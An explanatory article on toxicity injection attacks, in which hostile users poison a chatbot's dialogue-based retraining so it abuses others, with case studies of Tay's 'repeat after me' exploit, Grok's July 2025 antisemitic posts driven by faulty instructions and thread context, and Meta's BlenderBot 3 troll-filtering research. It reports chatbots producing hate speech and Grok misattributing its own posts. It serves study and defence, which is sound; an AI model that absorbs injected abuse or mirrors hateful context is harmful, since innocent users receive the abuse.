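# Toxicity injection attacks on open-domain chatbots

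## How a chatbot can learn toxicity from its users

A toxicity injection attack makes a chatbot abusive towards people who have said nothing offensive to it. Suppose a woman tells an open-domain chatbot, one meant to talk about any subject, that she has just repotted her tomatoes, and asks whether they need sun or shade. The chatbot replies that she is too stupid to keep a plant alive. It learned to respond this way weeks earlier, when its operator retrained it on recent conversations, including some with the attacker.

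Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) named the attack in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. They count any language that harms the user as toxic. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) add that a reply must be read together with the last few turns of the conversation. For example, "you're quite right" is harmless after a remark about the weather but can be toxic after a remark about an ethnic group.

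Most earlier research on toxic chatbots studied how to elicit toxicity, not how to inject it. To elicit toxicity, a researcher leaves the chatbot unchanged and writes queries that are likely to draw a toxic reply. ToxicBuddy, itself a chatbot, writes such queries automatically and keeps their wording harmless. This method measures how toxic the chatbot already was. But only the person who sought the abuse receives it, and Weeks and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from such queries about harm to ordinary users. An injection attack changes the chatbot itself so that it abuses other users.

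### What the model is trained to do

Developers usually build a chatbot by taking a general language model and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of dialogues. They cut each dialogue into pairs. One half of a pair is the context *c*, the last few turns. The other half is the response *r*, the turn that came next. The model *M* works in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position in the response it gives a probability to every token that could stand there. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this sum becomes as large as possible across all the pairs:

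$$L(c, r) = \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log M(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the token at position *t* and $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The formula adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in the recorded response, given the context and the response so far. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole response has a probability of 0.01 and the sum is about −4.6. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the sum rises to about −1.1 and the response becomes about 34 times as likely.

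The formula does not measure whether the response is kind, true, or sensible. If *r* is an insult, training makes the chatbot more likely to produce that insult after the same context and similar ones. What the chatbot learns therefore depends on whose words are used as *r*.

### Dialogue-based learning

A chatbot trained once on a fixed dataset becomes outdated, and hiring workers to write new dialogues costs money. A deployed chatbot's conversations with users provide thousands of new dialogues for free. Dialogue-based learning periodically fine-tunes the chatbot on these conversations.

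The idea that a model could learn from its conversation partner's replies comes from *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016). Weston's models answered questions about short stories and films, and a teacher responded with approval, a correction or a hint. In one method, the model predicted what the teacher would say to its answer, and it learned to answer correctly even without a separate reward for being right. But as *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) pointed out, the language was synthetic or templated and the teacher's feedback was scripted. The models therefore never had a teacher who was trying to mislead them.

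*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) brought the idea to open-ended chat with a "self-feeding chatbot."

1. The developers train a first version on conversations between two humans.
2. They deploy it, and it talks to users. After each user message a small classifier estimates from that message whether the user is satisfied with the conversation.
3. If the user seems satisfied, the system saves a new training pair, with the conversation so far as the context and the user's message as the response. If not, the chatbot asks what it should have said instead and the system saves the answer as a different kind of example.
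4. At intervals the developers retrain the model on the old and new examples together and put the new version in the old one's place. Collection then starts again.

Hancock and colleagues found that adding training examples from deployment made their models better at picking the right reply out of twenty candidates. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7% for a model that started with 20,000 human-to-human examples, but by only 1.6 points for one that started with 131,000.

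Note that in step 3 the user's message becomes the response and the chatbot's own messages never do. The reason is practical. A model that trains on its own output practises its own mistakes, and Hancock and colleagues measured the damage: when they added some 33,000 of the chatbot's replies as responses to imitate, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%. Keeping only the replies that users had seemed to like still left it at 22.7%. Human replies are simply better material. They also fit, because in small talk the two sides have the same job, and anything a user might say to the chatbot is something the chatbot might say to a user. (Hancock and colleagues were unsure whether the trick would carry over to settings where the two roles differ, as they do when one side asks for help and the other gives it.)

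A hostile user can exploit this loop. If the chatbot mentions that it spent the morning baking and the user answers with an insult, the system saves a pair with the remark as the context and the insult as the response. After the next round of training, the chatbot is slightly more likely to answer any user's harmless remark with abuse. If the hostile user continues, the earlier insults become part of the context in later pairs, and the model also learns to answer abuse with abuse. One such pair has almost no effect on a model trained on many polite ones, so the attacker needs enough of them to influence it.

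The rule that protects the chatbot from its own errors thus also gives the attacker control of the most influential half of the training pair. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) state the assumption behind this rule, which is that a sufficiently engaged human gives good replies that can "be treated as gold". They had some grounds for it. Their chatbots played characters in a fantasy game with more than 13,000 players, who came to enjoy themselves and earned rewards for staying in character. Over three rounds of training, the models improved steadily, using data that cost a fifth as much per utterance as data from paid workers.

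The satisfaction classifier might drop some abusive messages, since abuse often reads like displeasure. But Hancock and colleagues trained it on workers' ratings of the chatbot's replies, and the dissatisfied messages in their data mostly showed confusion or asked for clarification, not hostility. When the classifier does mark a message as dissatisfied, the chatbot asks the user for a better answer, which gives a hostile user a second chance to supply abusive text. The researchers also did not filter the conversations by hand. Some workers gave poor replies or misunderstood the task, and the researchers kept these conversations as noise that any deployment would have. Unlike the varied mistakes of careless users, however, an attacker's messages consistently steer the chatbot toward toxicity.

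Shuster and colleagues were more careful. They ran a safety classifier over both the players' turns and the models', and they deployed only retrieval models, which choose each reply from a fixed list of sentences. They could check the whole list for offensive language in advance, so an attacker could at worst have taught such a chatbot to choose unsuitable replies from a list of inoffensive sentences. Weeks and colleagues attacked generative models, which compose each reply token by token, so no one can check all their possible replies in advance.

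### What the attacker can reach

Weeks and colleagues assume an attacker who uses software to run one or more ordinary user accounts, which talk to the chatbot alongside other users. The attacker writes only one side of some conversations and cannot access the training code, see the rest of the data, or influence when the operator retrains. In older research on poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, the attacker could often write complete examples. Here the attacker writes the response but can only influence the context, because the chatbot wrote much of it.

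Weeks and colleagues did not study whether an operator could detect the attackers' accounts. An operator might notice a cluster of new users who do little but swear, and ban them before the next round of training. The results therefore show what poisoned conversations do once they are in the dataset, but give little indication of how hard it is to get them there.

Conversations with users are only one way a chatbot can learn toxicity. Toxic examples can also reach a training set through a doctored dataset on a public repository, a dishonest data supplier, or forum posts that developers later scrape. Ordinary users can exploit only the last of these. Cheruvu and colleagues list these routes along with a case that involves no attacker, in which developers train on Reddit threads that were already toxic, so a chatbot that turns abusive after an update has not necessarily been attacked.

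An attacker may care about how often the chatbot turns toxic, what kind of toxicity it produces (profanity, threats, hate speech, sexual harassment), and which queries set it off. An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the rate of toxic replies to all queries. Weeks and colleagues classify the 2016 corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an indiscriminate attack, and think people probably carried it out by hand. A backdoor attack tries to confine the toxicity to queries that contain a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a topic. The chatbot then behaves normally with anyone who doesn't use the trigger, including its developers. If most of the people who bring up a trigger topic belong to one group, that group receives most of the abuse. If the chatbot talks in a public thread, the attacker can return and use the trigger in front of everyone.

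### Weights and context

A chatbot's reply depends on its weights and its context, and an attacker can change either. Someone who goads a chatbot into swearing has changed only the context. The effect fades once the goading drops out of the turns that the model reads, and it reaches other users only if the attacker's text enters their context too, as can happen in a public thread or when a chatbot reads posts before it answers. A change to the weights affects every user of the new version and persists after the attacker leaves. Deleting the offending conversation after training does not undo the change, so the operator has to retrain the model or go back to an older copy.

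The distinction is useful mainly because one kind of change can turn into the other. Dialogue-based learning does this by training the model on its past conversations. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a second route, in which the attacker only sends prompts and rates the replies. An artificial prompt sometimes makes the model produce an unusual reply, and the attacker rewards that reply when it appears. After training on several hundred such ratings, the model showed the behaviour in ordinary conversations without the artificial prompt. The paper is mainly about planted knowledge, not abuse, but its result is evidence that what a model does in a contrived context can carry over to ordinary ones.

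A backdoor relies on an association between a trigger and abuse. This association is stored in the chatbot's weights and has no effect until the trigger appears in the context.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually measure an attack's success by the response toxicity rate (RTR), the percentage of test queries that receive a toxic reply. They report it separately for clean and toxic queries because a toxic reply is a more serious problem when the query was clean.

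Studies usually measure an attacker's effort by the injection rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, but they count it differently. Weeks and colleagues count conversations with at least one toxic message from the attacker, while Cheruvu and colleagues count single context-response pairs. If a conversation of ten turns yields five pairs, an attacker who plants one insult in each of a tenth of the conversations has an injection rate of 10% by the first count and 2% by the second. Both rates are proportions, so the effort needed to reach a given rate grows with the size of the service. With a million conversations, for example, an attacker would have to poison ten thousand to reach 1% by the first count.

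A toxicity classifier identifies the toxic replies, since there are thousands of replies and nobody reads them all by hand. Weeks and colleagues tuned theirs to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss many toxic replies. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are toxic, was 95.8%, and its recall, the share of toxic replies that it flags, was 65.9%. The true rate is the measured RTR times precision divided by recall, so if those figures held for chatbot replies, a measured RTR of 20% would mean a true rate of about 29%.

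The classifier's accuracy figures may not hold exactly for chatbot replies, because it was trained on Wikipedia comments. Its precision also falls when toxic replies are rare, since false alarms then make up a larger share of the replies it flags. An unattacked chatbot is a better check on very low toxicity rates. When Weeks and colleagues retrained their two models on unpoisoned conversations, the classifier flagged 0% and 0.04% of the replies to clean queries, so false alarms cannot account for much of the measured toxicity.

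Low recall is the more awkward problem, because a classifier misses some kinds of toxic reply more than others. Cheruvu and colleagues tested two widely used moderation services on replies that ignore signs of distress in the user's message, such as a hint of self-harm. OpenAI's service caught 36.5% of them and Google's Perspective caught 19.7%. An attacker who taught a chatbot to reply this way would barely raise the RTR measured with either service.

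## Two public incidents: Tay in 2016 and Grok in 2025

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. The public evidence does not show that Tay's weights changed, although many accounts treat the incident as the original toxicity injection attack, in which hostile users trained a chatbot to produce hateful messages. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the same platform, which Musk had renamed X. Like Tay, Grok read what users wrote and turned abusive in public within hours. xAI blamed Grok's context, not its weights.

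### Tay's sixteen hours online

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit unveiled Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Tay imitated a 19-year-old American girl and talked to anyone who tweeted at it or sent it a direct message. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft built it from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. The company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. MIT Technology Review reported that Tay had more than 50,000 followers and 96,000 tweets.

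The most detailed timeline comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who searched tweets and forum threads for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 that day, users of a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for trolling, opened a thread about Tay. For almost six hours they provoked it more or less at random. They found many of its replies funny, but Thomas saw no sign that the provocation had changed Tay's behavior. At about 16:50 a Twitter user noticed that Tay, when told to "repeat after me", would post whatever the user wrote next. Five minutes later someone posted instructions on the 4chan board, with an example showing that they worked.

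Tay went on to post Holocaust denial, praise of Hitler and a call for race war. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a second function that users exploited. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and caption it, and users sent it pictures of Hitler. In another exchange, a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay answered that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then switched to "repeat after me". Microsoft had built in some filters, and Thomas found a fixed rule for questions about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in video games. These protections evidently covered some of the replies Tay composed but did little to block text it copied.

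Tay signed off shortly after midnight, about sixteen hours after its launch. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and blocked the users who had prompted them, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. On 25 March Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in a blog post called "Learning from Tay's introduction". He blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of people who had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not specify, and called Microsoft's failure to prepare for the attack a critical oversight.

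The abuse of Tay was deliberate, but "coordinated" may be too strong a word for it. Walker (2016), writing in the magazine *Reason* the day after the launch, described forum regulars who began feeding Tay offensive lines soon after word of the trick spread. Thomas's timeline likewise shows people sharing a trick on a public board, which doesn't require a plan or a leader.

### What "learning" could have meant

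Tay's ability to copy text on command is well documented, but the origin of the function is less clear. Fortune (2016) described the copying as a way of keeping users engaged, which much older chatbots such as SmarterChild had also used. Thomas thought that a programmer must have written it as a fixed rule, since a system that had learned to chat would not follow a command so literally. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced the rule to ALICE, an open-source chatbot library that pairs users' phrases with set replies, or to something like it. His own test of ALICE fits this explanation poorly, because it answered "repeat after me" with three dots and copied his words only when he typed "repeat this". Thomas had no access to Tay's code and admitted that he might be wrong.

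Most accounts add that Tay learned from the abuse and then produced it unprompted. Microsoft encouraged this reading. Before the launch, Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News that Tay got smarter the more you talked to it, and in its first statement on the offensive tweets, the company attributed them to what happens "as it learns". Neither remark explains how Tay learned or how soon a conversation could affect it. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post by the security blogger flyingpenguin, quotes a press report in which a Microsoft spokeswoman said that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products". That sounds more like Microsoft collecting conversations to study than Tay retraining itself within an afternoon.

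At least four mechanisms could have made it look as though Tay was learning hatred:

- Tay copied a user's words on command and kept nothing.
- It picked up the tone of the current conversation from the last few turns. This effect would fade once those turns dropped out of its context.
- It saved users' sentences and later served them to other people as replies. Its weights would stay the same, and Microsoft could remove the effect by deleting the saved sentences.
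- Microsoft retrained it on that day's conversations, which would change its weights.

Only retraining would count as poisoning in the usual sense, although reusing saved sentences would harm other users in much the same way. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, insisted that it was a search engine and not AI at all. If so, reusing saved sentences would be more likely than retraining, but the commenter gave no evidence.

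Convincing evidence of either kind of learning would be a distinctive phrase that one user supplied and that Tay later used, unprompted, with someone else. In the first version of his post on Exploring Possibility Space, Thomas wrote that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come back in later conversations, which he called poisoning. He withdrew the claim after looking for an instance in which Tay had reused the text and finding none. His search was not conclusive, because Microsoft had by then deleted many tweets and he worked partly from cached pages and screenshots.

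Reports that claim Tay learned from users tend not to give such a phrase. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay absorbed the abuse until it began to produce it on its own, but the flaw the article describes is the "repeat after me" game. A later retrospective in *IEEE Spectrum*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also says that Tay internalised the trolls' language. Scholars have repeated this account. Neff and Nagy (2016) assume in *Talking to Bots* that Tay learned from Twitter users, although they studied how people perceived its personality and actions, not how it worked inside.

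Thomas quotes one case in which a chatbot apparently learned racism from a user. A developer wrote on a forum that their small chatbot had become casually racist a day or two after they switched it on. The developer read the logs and traced the racism to one vitriolic person. Months later the chatbot still made occasional racist remarks, though fewer than before. Nobody has verified this story, but the developer had checked who supplied the words and whether the chatbot went on using them with other people. Outsiders could not check either of these things for Tay, because only Microsoft held the logs.

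### How much of the abuse users dictated

No one seems to have published a count of Tay's toxic tweets that separates those it copied from those it composed. The best-known analysis, The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), drew on more than 96,000 tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies. The flyingpenguin post reported an analysis of tens of thousands of tweets and made the stronger claim that the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation". It included only a small, non-random sample, so readers cannot check that estimate. By contrast, Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* held that Tay itself had generated some of the most offensive tweets.

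Screenshots are a poor guide to how much of its offensive output Tay composed. As flyingpenguin pointed out, a user who had dictated a slur could capture just the last step of the exchange, so that Tay seemed to have come up with it alone. The most widely shared images therefore probably overstate how much Tay composed. On the other hand, someone who got a strange reply to an ordinary question had less reason to publicise it than a troll who had made Tay repeat a slur.

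Users clearly did not dictate a few of Tay's toxic replies. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. In the middle of a bland conversation, another user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, the inventor of atheism. The Verge also found that when people tweeted the name of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, Tay sometimes praised her and sometimes denied that she was a woman. Within fifteen hours, Tay both insulted feminism and declared its love for it.

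Some of these are toxic replies to clean queries by the definitions used here, because a question about whether the Holocaust happened is not toxic, even if the person asking hopes for a bad answer. But they do not show that users had taught Tay anything. The replies could have come from the public data Microsoft had trained it on, from earlier turns in the same conversation, or from what other users had told it that day. Thomas thought the Gervais reply looked like an ordinary error in machine-generated language, in which a system links words that often occur together (Hitler, totalitarianism, atheism) and attaches them to the wrong person. Tay's mixed views on feminism could also reflect a mixture of opinions in its data, whenever it had acquired them.

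Microsoft could have told these explanations apart by putting the same questions to a copy of Tay saved before the launch. If that copy also denied the Holocaust, the trolls had not caused that reply. Microsoft has not published the result of any such comparison. Weeks and colleagues included a similar control in their experiments by also retraining their models on conversations without poison.

No one can now calculate a response toxicity rate for Tay, because that would require a representative sample of its replies and the queries that prompted them, and many of the tweets are gone. Press reports describe a handful of toxic replies that users had not dictated, and even a thousand would have made up only about 1% of Tay's tweets. Most people who saw Tay's worst messages were probably reading what a troll had made it post, rather than receiving abuse in reply to their own tweets.

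The record supports the account that hostile users found a copying function in Tay and used it to publish hate speech under Microsoft's name. Tay also sent a small number of toxic replies, of uncertain origin, to people who had not asked for them. This does not prove that users poisoned Tay's training data, although the incident is usually described that way. Weeks and colleagues reasonably treat Tay as an example of what attackers want, but it is weak evidence that such attackers can change a model. Stronger evidence has to come from experiments, or from chatbots whose developers documented how the bots learned from the public, such as Meta's BlenderBot 3.

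### Grok and the text it read

Grok has an account on X that can reply publicly when people mention it in a public thread. In early July 2025, Musk promoted an update that he said would significantly improve its answers. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that on 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact found that the account was condemning Nazism by about 6 p.m. Eastern time and announced an hour later that xAI was removing posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. xAI froze the account that evening but left the private version of the chatbot running, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

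xAI explained the incident late on the following Friday, in a statement that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length. It traced the trouble to an update in a "code path upstream" of the bot, meaning software that does its work before the model writes a reply. For 16 hours, deprecated code (old code that developers mean to phase out) had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", extremist ones included. The company added that this was independent of the underlying language model.

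To see how old code could have this effect without any retraining, it helps to know what a modern chatbot reads before it answers. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe two inputs besides the user's question. One is a fixed set of instructions from the developer, often called the system prompt, which opens every conversation and sets out how the model should behave. The other is a set of documents that the system looks up because they match the question. On a social network, the posts above the question are a further input. In outline, a reply in a public thread comes about like this:

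1. A user mentions the chatbot under a post.
2. The operator's software combines the system prompt, the posts in the thread and the user's question into one text.
3. The model writes a reply to that text.
4. The reply appears in the thread, where the chatbot may read it the next time someone asks it something.

xAI blamed both the instructions and the posts. By its account the old code had given Grok instructions that the company had not intended it to receive. They told it to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging, as a human would. The instruction about tone was especially harmful, because it led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

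Suppose several people in a thread blame immigrants for a power cut, and a newcomer asks the chatbot when the lights will be back on. Under ordinary instructions, the model is unlikely to repeat the accusations, even though they are in its input. If it is instructed to match the tone of the thread, it becomes more likely to join in the blaming. In the notation of the training formula, xAI's account is that only the context *c* changed, not the model *M*.

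Instructions and posts differ in who can write them and how far they reach. The system prompt enters every conversation, but ordinary users cannot edit it. A post is open to anyone, but it affects only the replies for which the chatbot reads it. The faulty update made this second input more dangerous by changing the first, since the new instructions governed how strongly posts could steer the replies. Unlike a poisoner, an attacker who relies on posts also does not need to work harder against a larger service. One hateful post may be enough to affect the replies beneath it, however many users the chatbot has. (Saved memories, which an assistant reads back in later conversations, are another input of this kind.)

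A system prompt can also protect a chatbot. The Decoder quotes a published instruction that lets Grok disregard a user who tries to force a partisan answer to a political question. An operator can only find out by testing whether the model will follow such an instruction, because everything else in its context also affects the response.

### How far to trust xAI's account

The explanation comes from xAI, the company at fault, and outsiders can check only part of it. Some details are consistent with it. xAI left private chat open while it froze the public account, which makes sense if the fault was in software that served only the X bot. The company also removed the faulty code after 16 hours, and repairing a model's weights would usually take longer than deleting a few lines of code or text.

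xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" could mean that the company had not altered the weights that day, which may well be true, or that the weights played no part, which does not follow. An instruction to be blunt and match the tone of a thread does not mention Hitler, so the result also depended on the model being one that would respond with praise for him. The Decoder, which calls the company's apology a flimsy excuse, notes that Musk had talked of training Grok on "politically incorrect facts" and that xAI publishes its system prompts but little about its training data or alignment methods. A researcher could test the model's role by giving the same instructions and threads to several models. If the others did not behave as badly, Grok's training would be partly responsible.

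Musk gave a somewhat different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, which puts more responsibility on the people who provoked it. The two explanations are compatible, since an update that made Grok follow the tone of a thread would also have made it easier to provoke. PolitiFact found a third explanation on Grok's own account on the evening of 8 July, which attributed the posts to an earlier version of the model. This one is less credible, and it contradicts what xAI concluded three days later. A chatbot's remarks about its own faults are generated text like any other, but Grok's account also carried statements from the company, so readers could easily mistake one for the other.

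Officials reacted quickly to Grok's posts. According to Maginative, its offensive comments about Polish politicians became a matter for the European Commission, and Turkey blocked access to some of its content after Grok posted insults about President Erdoğan. Neither step was an inquiry into the technical cause, and no regulator or independent researcher seems to have published findings that confirm or refute xAI's explanation.

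### The incidents side by side

| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the weights change? | Not shown. Microsoft spoke of learning but did not describe how it worked. | Not during the incident, according to xAI. Outsiders cannot check this. |
| Did anyone attack on purpose? | Yes. Users shared the copying trick and used it to post hate speech. | Some users provoked it, if Musk is right, but the operator's own update made it vulnerable. |
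| Did harmless queries draw toxic replies? | Yes, in a few documented cases. | Yes, in at least one widely reported case. The number is unknown. |
| How fast could the operator undo it? | Microsoft withdrew Tay after about 16 hours and did not relaunch it. | xAI removed the code after 16 hours and later brought the account back. |

In the reported Grok case, a user asked it only to identify a woman in a screenshot, and the reply included an antisemitic insinuation about her surname. Storyboard18 describes the posts more generally as responses to user prompts but does not report how many of those prompts were hostile. The full threads would also be needed to tell how often users asked harmless questions in reply to harmful posts. This matters to the operator because a filter that inspects only the latest message would have let such a question through.

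The people whose posts influenced Grok had written for other people and need not have had Grok in mind, but the update gave their posts an effect close to that of an attack. An operator that defends only against deliberate attackers, for example by looking for suspicious accounts, would miss such posts.

Although both incidents lasted sixteen hours, their speed of repair is hard to compare. xAI could remove the old code, and Grok's next reply would no longer depend on it. If copying had been Tay's only fault, Microsoft could have disabled the copying function and relaunched within days. Instead, Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. It may have found deeper faults, or only feared another scandal. On 30 March, Tay went back online by accident during a test. It tweeted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck repeating one message several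 times a second until Microsoft took it down again. This return was too brief and too odd to show whether anything from the first day had stayed in the system. In December, Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo.

Grok's quick repair also depended on keeping the bad replies out of later training, because training on them could have added the fault to the model's weights. Deleting the posts, as xAI began to do that evening, lowers this risk and spares readers, but it cannot remove copies that other people have already made.

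## BlenderBot 3: learning from a public that includes trolls

On 5 August 2022 Meta opened a website where adults in the United States could talk to BlenderBot 3, an open-domain chatbot that the company planned to retrain on their conversations. Meta's researchers knew about Tay and expected some visitors to teach the chatbot abuse, so they studied how it could learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. They later published many of the conversations and reported the results of training on them.

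### Why Meta wanted conversations with the public

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *BlenderBot 3* that paid workers cannot replace real users, because workers talk about what they are instructed to, which may not be what the public wants to discuss.

The largest version of BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion weights. The chatbot could search the internet and store facts about the person it was talking to. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or down, and a thumbs down opened a list of reasons that included rudeness. A checkbox let them keep a conversation out of the research data. A safety classifier and a keyword filter checked each reply before it appeared, and the chatbot changed the subject if either flagged a problem. The same checks ran on the user's messages.

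Meta trained the model in large, separate batches and never during a conversation. A troll could therefore affect the current context immediately but could affect the weights only after the next round of training, so the researchers had time to inspect the data. Shuster and colleagues also wrote that nobody should deploy a retrained version before studying its safety.

The chatbot caused offence within days anyway. Fortune (2022) described a screenshot from the reporter Jeff Horwitz in which the chatbot called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". Silicon Republic's *Meta’s new AI chatbot thinks Trump is still US president* covered a factual error. According to The Media Leader's *Meta’s new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech* (2022), Horwitz wrote that one offensive exchange came from a fresh browser and a new conversation. If so, earlier goading cannot explain it. Nor can retraining,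 because Meta had not yet retrained the model on the public's conversations. The offensive material more likely came from the original training data, which included Reddit discussions, or from a web page the chatbot had found.

Pineau (2022), who managed fundamental AI research at Meta, called the replies painful to see but defended the public demo as necessary for building better systems. She reported that Meta had collected 70,000 conversations and that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 replies (about 290) as inappropriate.

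That figure probably understates the problem. In data from the first three and a half months, users flagged 0.1% of replies as inappropriate, but paid workers who read a sample judged 1.1% to be inappropriate. Of the replies that users had flagged, the workers rated 46% as good.

### Judging messages and judging users

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies how a system can learn from feedback when some of it is dishonest. In its benchmark, SafetyMix, a classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from simulated users. The benchmark therefore measures damage to a classifier, not to a chatbot's replies.

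The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier study. A tenth were unsafe, and half were deliberately hard to judge (for example, an insult without swear words). Each run used 200 training messages, about ten per user. In the main test, half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Ju and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. They weighted errors on safe and unsafe messages equally, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

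One way to find the false labels is to judge each example separately:

1. Split the training examples into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the other parts and use it to predict the missing labels.
3. Delete every example where the prediction and the user's label disagree.
4. Train the final classifier on the examples that remain.

A user-level method makes the same predictions but counts how often each user's labels differ from them. A user whose labels differ on one message in ten may have made a mistake or met a hard case, but one whose labels differ on seven in ten is probably a troll, and their other three labels are suspect too. The simplest version deletes everything from users above a chosen threshold. A combined version first deletes everything from the worst users, then deletes the suspicious examples from everyone else.

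A softer method gives each example *x* a score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)g$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over that user's other examples, and α sets how much the single example counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the system deletes anything that scores below 0.5. An example with an *f* of 0.4 scores 0.65 if the user's other examples average 0.9, so it stays. If they average 0.2, it scores 0.3 and the system deletes it.

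The table gives the classifier's error rate after each treatment. "Gaslight trolls" submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all as safe.

| Treatment of the training data | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Delete suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Delete suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
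| Delete suspicious users, then examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft user-level score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-level methods work best holds only for some of those methods. The gains came from combining evidence about users with evidence about individual examples. Deleting all of a user's examples worked less well against ordinary trolls than deleting single examples, partly because it also removed the trolls' correct labels.

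Against gaslight trolls, every filter in the table did more harm than good. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such subtle abuse. Without them, the model that checks the labels has little basis for detecting false ones. Gaslight trolling is also the case closest to a toxicity injection attack. In dialogue-based learning, a user's message usually has no label, and the system treats it as a good response unless something marks it as bad.

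The researchers also tried the approach on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. They used an existing safety classifier trained on other data, so the trolls in the sample could not corrupt it. Combining each message's score with the scores of the user's other messages detected bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone. This worked partly because, as Shuster and colleagues found, people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. However, the sample was small, the trolls had no reason to hide from a filter, and the paid workers who judged the messages marked poor responses of any kind, including nonsense and changes of subject.

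### What Meta found when it trained on the conversations

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, describe BlenderBot 3x, a version trained on the public's conversations. They analysed 227,637 of them, and called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial. (The paper also speaks of about 30% of participants.)

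Xu and colleagues call the threshold relatively arbitrary. Lowering it from 5% to 1% would have raised the adversarial share to 47%. Even at 5%, one flagged message makes any conversation of fewer than 20 messages count as adversarial, so the group includes people who swore once. The share also depended on publicity. A small trial before the launch, whose visitors came through advertisements, had a much lower proportion of adversarial conversations. After the press coverage, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta.

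Paid workers rated a sample of about 13,000 messages and judged 10% of the users' messages inappropriate, rising to 23% in adversarial conversations. They judged 0.6% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Applied to all the replies in the data, these rates imply about 19,000 inappropriate replies in adversarial conversations and 12,000 in standard ones, so more than a third went to users whose conversations were largely civil.

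With data like this, users' messages no longer reliably made good training responses. Xu and colleagues tested this on a smaller version of BlenderBot 3, with 3 billion weights, using an automatic judge of reply quality. Training on all the users' messages lowered the share of good replies from 83% to 79%, while training on all the chatbot's own replies raised it to 84%. Hancock and colleagues had found the opposite four years earlier, with a weaker chatbot and paid conversation partners. By 2022 the chatbot was writing better messages than the public, with the workers rating 83% of its messages good but only 66% of the users'. The test may also have favoured text in the chatbot's style. Xu and colleagues did not report how toxic the version trained on users' messages became. Weeks and colleagues studied that question in the laboratory with a BlenderBot model.

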